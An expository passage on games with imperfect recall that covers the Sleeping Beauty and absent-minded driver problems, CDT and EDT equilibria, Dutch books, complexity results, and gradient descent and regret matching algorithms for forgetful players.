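The CDT formula above weights each node by the probability that play reaches it, so the player needs no belief about which node it is at. An agent that decides in the middle of the game usually reasons from such a belief, and philosophers disagree about how to form it. Their standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga presented in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

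Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of awakenings follow heads. Halfers answer 1/2, because Sleeping Beauty was certain to wake however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the toss from waking.

Tewolde and colleagues generalise both answers. Generalised thirding sets the probability of being at a node to the probability of reaching it, divided by the expected number of visits to the infoset. Generalised double halving first divides the probability among the complete paths that pass through the infoset, without giving extra weight to paths that visit it more than once. It then splits each path's share equally among its visits. Double halving is named after halfers who would still answer 1/2 after learning that it is Monday.

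At a junction, the driver who continues with probability 2/3 believes that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5 if he is a thirder and 2/3 if he is a halfer. Whether he keeps his plan depends on how he combines this belief with a decision theory:

- With thirding and CDT, he values both actions at 8/5 and has no reason to change.
- With halving and EDT, he values continuing with probability p at 4p − 3p², exactly as he did in the bar, so he keeps his plan.
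- With halving and CDT, he values continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so he abandons the plan and continues.
- With thirding and EDT, he values continuing with probability p at (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This is highest at about 0.53, so he abandons the plan in the other direction.

A reader's comment on Wei Dai's blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, which has the same title as Aumann and colleagues' paper, identifies the mistake in the last calculation. The calculation counts a journey past both exits twice, although the driver receives only one payoff for it. Thirding gives extra weight to paths with more visits, and EDT multiplies the effect of an action by the number of visits, so an agent that uses both counts the visits twice. An agent that combines halving with CDT doesn't count them at all.

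Even a thirder who keeps his plan may value the game differently once it has started. At the bar, the driver considers 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at a junction he values the trip at 8/5 and refuses the offer. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper, Aumann and colleagues describe a passenger for whom a lottery ticket is a bad bet at the start but a good one on average at a junction. They argue that such changes in value don't undermine their earlier conclusion, because a decision that is optimal at the planning stage remains optimal at the moment of action.

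### Bets that guarantee a loss

Philosophers often test a set of beliefs by looking for a Dutch book, a series of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) sets out one that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised in 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes, he offers another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If she takes every bet, she loses 5 overall however the coin lands, because on heads she wakes once and wins back only 10 of the 15 she lost, while on tails she wakes twice and loses 20 after winning 15.

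Beauty accepts the Sunday bet because it is fair. If she is a halfer who follows CDT, she considers only the current bet when she wakes. She thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so this bet also looks fair to her, and a tiny bonus is enough to make her accept it. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that, if the coin landed tails, accepting now means accepting on both days and losing 20. She values the bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and refuses it. A thirder who follows CDT also refuses, because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads.

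A reversed set of bets guarantees a loss for thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday, Beauty can bet to win 15 on heads or lose 15 on tails. At each awakening, she can bet to lose 20 on heads or win 5 on tails. If she takes every bet, she again loses 5 whichever way the coin lands. The table shows how each kind of agent values the awakening bets. Agents who value a bet at 0 accept it if the bookmaker adds a tiny bonus.

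| Beliefs and decision theory | Hitchcock's awakening bet | Reversed awakening bet |
|---|---|---|
| Halving with CDT | 0 (sure loss) | −7.5 |
| Thirding with EDT | −10 | 0 (sure loss) |
| Halving with EDT | −5 | −5 |
| Thirding with CDT | −3.33 | −3.33 |

Calculated before the experiment, always accepting the awakening bet is worth −5 in both versions. A halfer who follows EDT also gets −5. A thirder who follows CDT gets −5 divided by 1.5, the average number of awakenings, which has the correct sign. Piccione and Rubinstein had already noticed the weakness of halving in 1997. In a similar game, they described a bet that gains 1.1 or loses 1 at each visit. A halfer always accepts it, although it loses money on average. Their calculation treated each bet separately, as CDT does.

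According to Conitzer, the philosopher Rachael Briggs proved a more general result in 2010, that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are immune to Dutch books in the Sleeping Beauty problem and variants of it. Tewolde and colleagues report a related result from a 2022 working paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer. An optimal plan is always an equilibrium for an agent with either combination, so the agent never has a reason to abandon it. These results do not establish which combination is correct. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halving against Hitchcock's bets by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for this problem, but a defender of CDT can use the same bets to argue for thirding.

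Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes, and Conitzer constructs a case in which she does not. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. Monday's room is white or black, and a second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she takes every bet, she is certain to lose 2.

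In a white room, halfers and thirders agree that there is a 2/3 probability that Tuesday's room is not grey. An agent who follows CDT expects a return of 22 for a price of 24, so she refuses. An agent who follows EDT may reason that the white and black rooms are so alike that accepting in one is evidence of accepting in the other. She then expects a 2/3 chance of gaining 18 and a 1/3 chance of losing 24, an average gain of 4, so she accepts. Her mistake comes from a biased sample, because being in a white room rules out the one case in which a bet in a black room would lose.

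EDT equilibrium avoids this problem because its definition applies a change only to visits within one infoset, and the white and black rooms are different infosets. This limit may be hard to defend in software, where two copies of a program that receive slightly different inputs will often behave alike. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence could easily extend the reasoning to both copies.

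### Before the game or in the middle of it

Piccione and Rubinstein took no firm view on how to resolve the driver's paradox, but they called commitment to the best advance plan the normative rule of behaviour. The simplest argument for judging strategies in advance is that the calculation then gives the player's actual average payoff. The driver who switches from 2/3 to 1/3 thinks he gains 0.2, but as a policy the switch lowers his average payoff by 1/3.

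*Imperfect-Recall Games* judges strategies in advance for AI systems and teams, because a system's designer cares about its overall results, whereas a person may care most about how an action affects their present self. Another reason is technical. Judging in advance requires no beliefs at infosets that the strategy never reaches, whereas an agent that judges from the present must form beliefs about a situation that its own strategy rules out. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass also let players commit to their strategies before the game starts, but require those strategies to remain optimal even in situations that the players would not normally reach.

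Wei Dai goes further and asks why the driver should deliberate at the junction at all. The driver could remember the plan, or work it out again from the beginning, and carry it out. Updateless decision theory, which Dai favours, gives the same recommendation, since in problems like this one it amounts to following the best advance plan. This also avoids poor equilibria, since a CDT equilibrium need not be the best plan. People may find the approach too alien to follow, as Dai acknowledges, but an AI system could be built to follow it. Dai also acknowledges that it makes no use of the probability of being at the first exit, which intuitively ought to matter.

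One reason to judge from the present is that a player only ever acts at a particular moment. Some players have no planning stage, and others may have forgotten the plan as well as the past. Judging in advance can also overlook serious mistakes in rare situations. Suppose the player remembers its first press in the game where two left presses earn 1. It presses left first with a tiny probability ε, and always presses right second. After a left press, switching the second press to left would gain 1. In advance, the same change is worth only ε, so a designer who accepts small errors might never make it. That matters if the system reaches this situation more often than its designer expected.

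A present-moment view also draws attention to what a player can pass on to its later self. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who can see the enemy but cannot describe its position to the artillery, though he can send an order to fire. Likewise, a player that will forget a detailed report may be able to remember the decision it reached after reading it. If so, it can do better than a player bound by a plan that ignores the report. An analyst who judges from before the game can allow for this by adding the remembered decision to the game tree as something the later player sees.

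Whether the best advance plan remains optimal when the player acts also depends on how the player forgets. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board studies drivers whose information does not divide into infosets. For example, a driver might recognise the first exit when he is there, but be unsure at the second which one he has reached. Board constructs a case of this general kind in which the best advance plan is not optimal when the driver acts, and shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

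For a system whose designer fixes its behaviour in advance, the optimal plan is the better standard, because the designer can coordinate all the infosets at once. The equilibrium standards help predict what happens without that coordination. A system that reconsiders each decision separately, or a training method that improves its strategy in small steps, can get stuck on pressing left twice because none of the changes it tries improves the result.

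## How hard these games are to solve

Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave a method for finding a maxmin strategy in a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall. The method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game tree. They also showed that the problem becomes much harder when a player forgets. In some games with forgetful players, the solution the designer wants does not exist.

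### The forgetful penalty shoot-out

*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives an example of a finite game with no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* presents a variation of it as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. Her shot is on target only if the two choices agree. The goalkeeper jumps left or right without seeing either choice. The shooter earns 3 for a goal and −1 for a miss or a save, and the goalkeeper earns the opposite.

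This game differs from the earlier button game with an opponent only in its payoffs. The side the goalkeeper leaves open corresponds to the opponent's guess. If the shooter scores with probability s, she earns 3s − (1 − s) = 4s − 1 on average. As in the button game, she can guarantee at most a 1/4 chance of scoring, which she does by tossing a coin at each choice. Her maxmin value is therefore 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0.

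The goalkeeper cannot reduce her chance of scoring below 1/2. His best strategy is to jump each way with equal probability, which limits her payoff to 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1. This is her minmax value, the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

The two values differ by 1, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy would be a best response to the other's, and the shooter would have to earn both at least 1 and at most 0.

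### When an equilibrium exists

The same argument works for every two-player zero-sum game. Call a pair of strategies an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves two statements:

- If the gap between the minmax and maxmin values is at most ε, the game has an ε-equilibrium.
- If the game has an ε-equilibrium, the gap is at most 2ε.

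With ε = 0, they imply that a Nash equilibrium exists exactly when the gap is zero.

To prove the first statement, let the first player use a maxmin strategy and the second a minmax strategy. The resulting payoff lies between the two values. The first player cannot raise it above the minmax value, and the second cannot push it below the maxmin value, so neither can gain more than the difference between the values by deviating. For the second statement, suppose an ε-equilibrium gives the first player u. The first player's best reply earns at most u + ε, so the minmax value is at most u + ε. The second player's best reply leaves the first with at least u − ε, so the maxmin value is at least u − ε. The two values therefore differ by at most 2ε.

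In the shoot-out, this means at least one player could gain 1/2 or more by switching, whatever strategies the players choose. The theorem also holds for mixed strategies, although in this game they would close the gap by letting the shooter remember a coin toss.

The shoot-out has A-loss recall, because the shooter forgets only her own action. For such games, Čermák and colleagues give a test based on the coarsest perfect-recall refinement, in which the player gets back the memory it lost. The forgetful game has a Nash equilibrium if and only if the refined game has one with the same behaviour at all infosets that forgetting merges. A shooter who remembers her first choice has only one equilibrium strategy, which is to pick a side at random and repeat it. She therefore behaves differently after left than after right, and forgetting merges those two infosets, so the shoot-out fails the test.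 Without A-loss recall, passing the test still guarantees an equilibrium, but failing it does not rule one out.

Lambert and colleagues proved that a CDT equilibrium always exists, but an EDT equilibrium may not. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows this by making the shooter absentminded, so that she cannot tell her first choice from her second and must choose left with the same probability each time. Tossing a coin still guarantees her 0, and the goalkeeper still cannot hold her below 1. Each player now has only one infoset, so an EDT equilibrium would also be a Nash equilibrium, which the gap between 0 and 1 rules out. Both players tossing coins is a CDT equilibrium, because neither gains by changing the choice on a single visit to an infoset. The paper then varies the shooter's payoff for a shot to the left that the goalkeeper saves. An EDT equilibrium exists only when this payoff is at least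 3, which makes a save on the left at least as good for her as a goal.

### Turning a logic problem into a game

A single player always has an optimal plan, but finding it can be hard. Computer scientists usually prove the difficulty by showing that a fast method for solving games with forgetful players would also solve a problem they already consider hard.

The problem here is 3-SAT. It starts from a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. Čermák and colleagues use this two-clause example in a related proof:

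(w or not y or z) and (not x or y or not z).

In the corresponding game, chance draws one of the clauses with equal probability. The player then assigns "true" or "false" to each variable in that clause, one at a time. At each step, the player knows only which variable it is assigning, and has forgotten the clause and its earlier answers. All nodes where it assigns y therefore form one infoset, even though it has just assigned w in one clause and x in the other. The player earns 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise.

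If each letter also stands for the probability of answering "true" for that variable, the expected payoff is

U = 1 − ½[(1 − w)y(1 − z) + x(1 − y)z].

The player can earn 1 by always answering "true" for w and "false" for x, which satisfies both clauses.

A pure strategy gives each variable the same truth value in every clause, so it is an assignment. Its expected payoff is the share of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Randomizing cannot beat the best assignment, because the player is not absentminded. The player can therefore earn 1 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The game tree needs only 15 nodes per clause plus a root, so a fast method for finding the best payoff in forgetful games would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A player that remembered the clause would always earn 1, because it could answer differently in different clauses.

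3-SAT is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. It is also NP-hard, meaning a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is called NP-complete.

In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues proved that the forgetful player's problem is NP-hard even in games without absentmindedness where the tree has depth 4 and each infoset offers two actions. With three actions per infoset, depth 3 is enough. If absentmindedness is allowed, the problem is NP-hard even with a single infoset and a tree of depth 3.

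### Why an approximate answer can also be hard

A designer might accept a strategy slightly worse than the best one. In the 3-SAT games, a loss of 1/8 is easy to achieve. If each clause has three different variables, only one of the eight combinations of answers fails it, so a player who tosses a coin for every answer earns 7/8.

For some formulas, the best possible payoff in the corresponding game is 7/8. One example has three variables and eight clauses, one for each way of choosing which variables to negate. Every assignment satisfies exactly seven of the eight clauses.

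Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that improving on the coin tosses is hard in general. For any small δ above 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + δ of the clauses. A method that always found a strategy within 0.12 of the best payoff would earn at least 0.88 on a satisfiable formula. With δ = 0.004, it could earn at most 0.879 on a formula of the other kind, so we could use its payoff to tell the two kinds apart. *Imperfect-Recall Games* concludes that when payoffs range from 0 to 1, finding a strategy within any constant below 1/8 of the best payoff is NP-hard.

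### Irrational probabilities

Exact solutions raise a separate problem, because the best probabilities may be impossible to write down as fractions. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, give a one-player game in which all decision nodes belong to one infoset. If the player goes left with probability p, its expected payoff is

U = −2p³ − (1 − p)³.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)² = 2p², so the player's best strategy uses the probability p = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. This number is irrational even though all payoffs in the tree are whole numbers.

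The square root arises because absentmindedness raises p to a power. A single player without absentmindedness doesn't need irrational probabilities, since one of its pure strategies is always optimal. With an opponent, the player may need them again, because a maxmin strategy often has to make several of the opponent's replies equally damaging. Čermák and colleagues describe a game with A-loss recall in which the player makes two binary choices and forgets the first. If it picks the first option with probability a in the first choice and c in the second, its guaranteed payoff is the smallest of 3ac, 3(1 − a)(1 − c) and a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c. At the maximum, all three are equal, which gives c = 1 − a and 5a² − 5a + 1 = 0, so a is (5 + √5)/10 or (5 − √5)/10. Both values guarantee the player 0.6.

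Exact comparisons can therefore be difficult even without absentmindedness. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* proves that solving a two-player game of this kind is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, even if one player has A-loss recall and the other has perfect recall. The square-root-sum problem asks how a sum of square roots of whole numbers compares with a given whole number, and the two can be so close that telling them apart takes many decimal places.

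### Results for each standard of good play

To compare the standards, researchers place each problem in a complexity class. Besides NP, the results for forgetful players involve these classes:

- P contains the problems that some method can solve in polynomial time.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that ask whether some choice succeeds against every possible reply, where each choice and reply is short and the outcome is easy to check.
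- ∃ℝ contains problems that ask whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities.
- ∃∀ℝ contains problems that ask whether some real numbers satisfy such conditions for all values of certain other variables.
- PPAD contains search problems that always have a solution because of a fixed-point argument, such as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in a game with perfect recall.
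- PLS contains search problems that always have a solution because a series of improvements among finitely many options must end.
- CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS, including the search for a point that no small change improves to first order.

The table combines results from Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper and *Imperfect-Recall Games*, including some earlier results that both papers build on. "High precision" means that the running time may grow only with the number of correct digits. "Moderate precision" allows it to grow with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so each extra digit may take about ten times as long or more. A "complete" problem is in the class and is as hard as anything in it.

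| Players | Standard and task | Exact | High precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Optimal plan: can the player reach a given payoff? | ∃ℝ-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| One | EDT equilibrium: find one | No result | PLS-complete* | P* |
| One | CDT equilibrium: find one | No result | CLS-complete | P |
| Several | Nash equilibrium: does one exist? | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
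| Several | EDT equilibrium: does one exist? | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Several | CDT equilibrium: find one | No result | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

\* With a fixed limit on the number of actions at each infoset.

Solving a one-player game exactly is ∃ℝ-complete because any polynomial can be the payoff of a forgetful player. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* reports that the problem is only NP-complete without absentmindedness. This is because some pure strategy is then optimal, and its payoff is easy to check.

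With more than one player, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists is hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves this by adding an opening move to the shoot-out. The goalkeeper can stop immediately, in which case both players earn 0, or continue. If he continues, a fair coin sends the players either to the shoot-out or to another zero-sum game, G. For any strategy the shooter uses in the shoot-out, the goalkeeper has a reply that keeps her from earning more than 0. If the shooter can guarantee at least 0 in G, the goalkeeper gains nothing by continuing, and stopping is part of an equilibrium. If she cannot, he prefers to continue. The players then reach the shoot-out with positive probability, and no pair of strategies there is stable, so the whole game has no equilibrium. Deciding whether it has one is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the shooter can guarantee at least 0 in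 G.

### Why CDT equilibria are easiest to find

Because the CDT formula is linear, a program can check a strategy by trying each pure action at each infoset. Under EDT, a change at an infoset applies every time the player visits it, so the value of the change can be a high-degree polynomial. Checking one infoset then requires finding the polynomial's maximum, which can be NP-hard if the infoset has many actions. This difference between CDT and EDT disappears in games without absentmindedness.

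The existence proof for CDT equilibria in *Imperfect-Recall Games* also suggests a way to look for them. For each action a at an infoset, let g(a) be the gain from switching to a on one visit, or 0 if switching would not help. Then replace the current probability σ(a) with

[σ(a) + g(a)] / [1 + Σ g(b)], where the sum runs over all actions b at that infoset.

This raises the probability of actions with large gains. Applying it at every infoset of every player gives a continuous map from strategies to strategies. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged. At such a point, g(a) must equal σ(a) times the sum of the gains. The average benefit of switching, weighted by the current probabilities, is zero, so at least one action in use has no gain. For that action, g(a) is zero and σ(a) is positive, so the sum of the gains must be zero, which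 is the condition for a CDT equilibrium.

This argument places the problem in PPAD, so forgetting does not make CDT equilibria harder to find than Nash equilibria in games with perfect recall. An earlier proof by Lambert and colleagues converted the imperfect-recall game into a perfect-recall game with special symmetries. That game could be too large for the proof to yield the same complexity result.

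For one player, moderate precision is even easier to reach. A program can repeatedly change the strategy in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. Each useful step raises the payoff by at least an amount that depends on the permitted error, and the payoff has an upper limit, so the number of steps is limited too.

A designer may want a good CDT equilibrium, not just any CDT equilibrium. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues showed that deciding whether a game has a CDT equilibrium with at least a given payoff is NP-hard. An optimal plan is a CDT equilibrium, so finding the best equilibrium is as hard as finding the best plan.

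### Why removing chance does not help

In the 3-SAT game, chance draws the clause, but Hansen and colleagues show that an absentminded player's own moves can replace the chance draw. Suppose the player presses left or right twice at the same infoset, pressing left with probability p each time. Left-right and right-left each occur with probability p(1 − p), so they are equally likely for any p. If the player earns 0 whenever the presses match, the two mismatches work like a fair coin. The player does best to set p = 1/2, which makes a mismatch most likely.

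Three such pairs can select one of eight clauses. Each clause comes up with probability (1/4)³ = 1/64, and the player otherwise earns nothing. The player can earn 8/64 if the formula is satisfiable, but at most 7/64 for the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses. Deciding which payoff is possible still requires determining whether the formula is satisfiable.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* extends this idea to its hardness results for all three standards of good play. It moves all chance moves to the root and replaces them with a single absentminded infoset, which the player may have to visit several times. The number of visits grows only logarithmically with the size of the tree.

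The construction needs absentmindedness. In a single-player game without chance or absentmindedness, the player can find the ending with the highest payoff and choose the actions that lead to it. These actions cannot conflict because no infoset occurs twice on the path.

Games without chance can also be hard to solve when there is an opponent. In another proof by Hansen and colleagues, an absentminded player names a clause of a Boolean formula twice and is heavily penalized if the two names differ. The opponent then assigns truth values without knowing the clause, and loses if those values don't satisfy it. The game has a Nash equilibrium if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether an equilibrium exists is also NP-hard for games without chance.

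### Measuring and minimising exploitability

A designer who already has a strategy for the forgetful player may want to know how badly an opponent could hurt it. If the opponent has perfect recall, this is much easier than finding the best strategy. Once the forgetful player's strategy is fixed, that player's decision nodes behave like chance nodes, so the opponent faces a one-player game with perfect recall. A program can solve this game in polynomial time by working backwards from the endings. At each of the opponent's infosets, it weights the nodes by the probability of reaching them and chooses the best action.

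A game from Čermák and colleagues' hardness proof shows the difference. A forgetful player names a clause, and its opponent names one without seeing that choice. If the clauses differ, the player earns 0. If they match, the player must give a truth value for each variable in the clause, having forgotten which clause it named. With the payoffs simplified, it earns 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise.

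Suppose the player names each of the eight clauses in the unsatisfiable formula equally often and always answers "true". For each clause, the opponent can multiply the probability that the player names it by the probability that the player satisfies it, then pick the clause with the smallest product. This is the clause in which all three variables are negated, and the player earns 0. If the player tosses a coin for each answer instead, every product is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64, so the player guarantees itself 7/64, which is the most any strategy can guarantee for this formula.

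For any satisfiable formula with eight clauses, the player can guarantee 1/8 by naming each clause equally often and following a satisfying assignment. Finding the least exploitable strategy in this game therefore means solving 3-SAT, although checking a proposed strategy takes only a few multiplications. The problem is hard even though the player has A-loss recall, a mild form of forgetting, and the opponent has perfect recall.

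The calculation finds a strategy's worst-case payoff, so it can show which of two strategies is less exploitable. A strategy's exploitability is the maxmin value minus that payoff, and the maxmin value is hard to compute. Using the maxmin value of a player with restored memory instead, which is at least as high, gives an upper limit on exploitability. In the example, that value is 1/8, so coin-tossing has an exploitability of at most 1/8 − 7/64 = 1/64, though its true exploitability is 0.

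If the opponent is forgetful too, even checking a strategy's worst case can be hard, because finding the opponent's best reply means solving a one-player forgetful game. In general, this raises the complexity of the approximate maxmin problem from NP to Σ₂ᵖ. A-loss recall is an exception, since best replies remain easy to find.

Restricting the player to pure strategies doesn't remove the difficulty. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, note that pure strategies are easier to predict and verify, which matters in safety-critical systems. But even with perfect recall, finding the pure strategy with the best guarantee can be NP-hard if the game includes chance moves. Hansen and colleagues credit this result to Blair and co-workers. Koller and Megiddo proved that the corresponding problem for games with imperfect recall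 is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### What hardness means for ordinary games

These results concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe, no polynomial-time method can solve every forgetful game. Many games may still be easy to solve, and the proofs do not show how often hard ones arise in practice. For example, the 3-SAT games force a player to reuse the same answers in many conflicting situations, but real applications may not.

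The size of the game tree is also a poor guide to difficulty. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an algorithm for approximate Nash equilibria that runs in polynomial time if the total number of actions across all infosets is fixed, however large the tree. The algorithm divides the space of strategies into smaller and smaller regions and checks which ones contain an equilibrium. For example, an agent that chooses between good and bad behaviour at a single infoset has only one probability to set, whether its evaluator can test it twice or a hundred times.

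In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested how hard one-player problems are to solve in practice, using 61 examples including simulated safety tests, searches under privacy constraints and randomly generated trees. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best strategy if it finishes, finished only 28% of them. It finished no simulation problem with more than about 100,000 nodes, and no other problem with more than about 20,000.

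Methods that search only for CDT equilibria did better than the theory guarantees. The paper reports detailed results for six problems that Gurobi solved, and these methods found the best strategy in all six, usually within seconds. But the problems that Gurobi can finish may be the easier ones. On a random tree with about 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a strategy worth 0.69 when it ran out of time, while the other methods' typical results ranged from 0.55 to 0.65. The researchers also constructed a game in which these methods stop at an equilibrium whose payoff is arbitrarily far below the best.

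## Algorithms for finding good strategies

The hardness results make it unlikely that any method can solve every forgetful player's game both quickly and optimally. Someone who needs a strategy has to choose between speed and a guarantee of optimality, and the right choice depends partly on whether there is an opponent.

| Method | What it looks for | What it guarantees | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
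| Gradient descent, regret matching | CDT equilibrium of a one-player game | No small change helps, to first order | The payoff may be far below the best |
| Gurobi, a general solver | Optimal plan | The best payoff, if it finishes | Small trees |
| Sum-of-squares relaxation | Optimal plan or Nash equilibrium | A proof that the answer is right | Few infosets |
| Branch and bound | Maxmin strategy | A result within a chosen error | Small trees without absentmindedness |
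| Belief graph | Coordinated strategy for a team | The same solution as the original game | Teammates with little private information |

### Gradient descent step by step

The methods in the first row start from any strategy and improve it repeatedly. They use the values D(a) from the CDT formula, which are also the partial derivatives of the player's payoff. A program can compute all of them by going through the tree twice, finding the probability of reaching each node on the way down and the expected payoff from that node on the way up.

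Projected gradient descent then does two things at each infoset:

1. It adds η · D(a) to the probability of each action a, where η is a fixed step size.
2. It replaces the resulting numbers with the nearest valid probabilities. With two actions, this means subtracting the same amount from both so that they add up to 1. If one of them is then negative, it becomes 0 and the other becomes 1.

For example, the absentminded driver continues with probability p at each exit and earns 4p − 3p², with D(continue) = 4 − 2p and D(exit) = 4p. At a starting point of p = 1/2, these values are 3 and 2. A step with η = 0.1 raises the probabilities of continuing and exiting to 0.8 and 0.7, and subtracting 0.25 from each makes them sum to 1 again, giving 0.55 and 0.45. Each further step moves p 30% of the remaining distance to the best plan, p = 2/3.

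With η = 1, the same method moves from 1/2 to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With η = 1/3 it would reach 2/3 in one step, but the best step size differs from game to game, so users normally have to try several.

### Regret matching step by step

Regret matching has no step size. At each infoset, it keeps a running total for every action, called the action's regret, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

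1. Compute D(a) for each action, and the average of these values weighted by the current probabilities.
2. Add to each action's total the difference between its D(a) and the average.
3. In the variant called regret matching+, reset any negative total to zero.
4. Choose each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, keep the current strategy.

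If the driver uses regret matching+ and again starts at 1/2, the average of 3 and 2 is 2.5. The totals are therefore 0.5 for continuing and −0.5 for exiting, and the reset raises the negative total to 0, so he continues with probability 1. In the second round, D(continue) = 2, D(exit) = 4 and the average is 2. The totals become 0.5 and 2, so p = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. In the third round, D(continue) = 3.6, D(exit) = 0.8 and the average is 1.36. The totals become 2.74 and 1.44, so p is about 0.656.

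| Round | Gradient descent, η = 0.1: p | Payoff | Gradient descent, η = 1: p | Payoff | Regret matching+: p | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 1.250 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 1.293 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.585 | 1.313 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 1.324 | 1 | 1 | 0.656 | 1.333 |
| 4 | 0.627 | 1.329 | 0 | 0 | 0.664 | 1.333 |

The first two rounds of regret matching+ make the payoff worse. But as the totals grow, each new difference changes their proportions less, so the steps shrink without any tuning.

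Programs for large perfect-recall games such as poker have long used regret matching inside counterfactual regret minimisation. In two-player zero-sum games, that method's guarantee applies to the average of the strategies from all rounds, and the strategy itself may keep changing from round to round. For a forgetful player, researchers instead use the strategy from the final round.

Until recently, no theory explained why that should work. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues gave a proof for regret matching+ in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025). They measure a strategy by its KKT gap, which is the sum over all infosets of the largest gain the CDT formula gives at each one. The number of rounds needed to reduce this gap to ε grows at most like 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted gap may take 16 times as many rounds. With several infosets,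 this bound requires suitable starting totals. If the totals start at zero, as they usually do, the proven bound is weaker, at 1/ε⁸.

Plain regret matching, without the reset, can be exponentially slower. An action that does badly early on can build up a large negative total regret, and it then gets no probability until that total is positive, even if it has become the only good action. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a game for two teammates in which this wait gets longer and longer. Such a team is equivalent to one forgetful player with two infosets, so forgetful players can face the same problem.

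### Where each method gets stuck

Both methods can stop at a poor CDT equilibrium, though not always the same one. For example, on the earlier road with three exits, a driver who continues with probability c earns 6c²(1 − c), and always exiting is a CDT equilibrium that earns 0.

If regret matching+ starts at c = 0.8, exiting looks better than continuing in the first round. Only exiting gets a positive total, so the driver then always exits, which means c = 0. Both values of D are zero there, so the totals stop changing and the method stays at c = 0. The same thing happens from any start between 2/3 and 1, which is a third of all possible starts. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 moves from 0.8 to about 0.70 and then settles at the best plan, c = 2/3.

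Large first steps can also help. Tewolde and colleagues describe a payoff curve with a low peak in the middle and its highest values at both ends. Gradient descent that starts near the middle peak climbs it and gets a ninth of the best payoff. Regret matching jumps straight to one end from almost any of the same starting points and stays there.

### The 2026 benchmark study

Tewolde and colleagues compared these methods on their 61 one-player problems, the largest of which has about 23 million nodes. The problems come from three families:

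- The simulation problems extend the earlier safety-testing example. The tests can cover several scenarios, such as city and motorway driving for an autonomous car, and the agent may act several times after deployment.
- In the detection problems, an agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable people, choosing one person per round. It remembers the suitable people it finds but forgets having asked the others, so it may ask them again. One version is the game Battleship for a player who forgets every miss.
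- The random problems have random trees, payoffs and infosets. They guard against a benchmark made up only of convenient cases.

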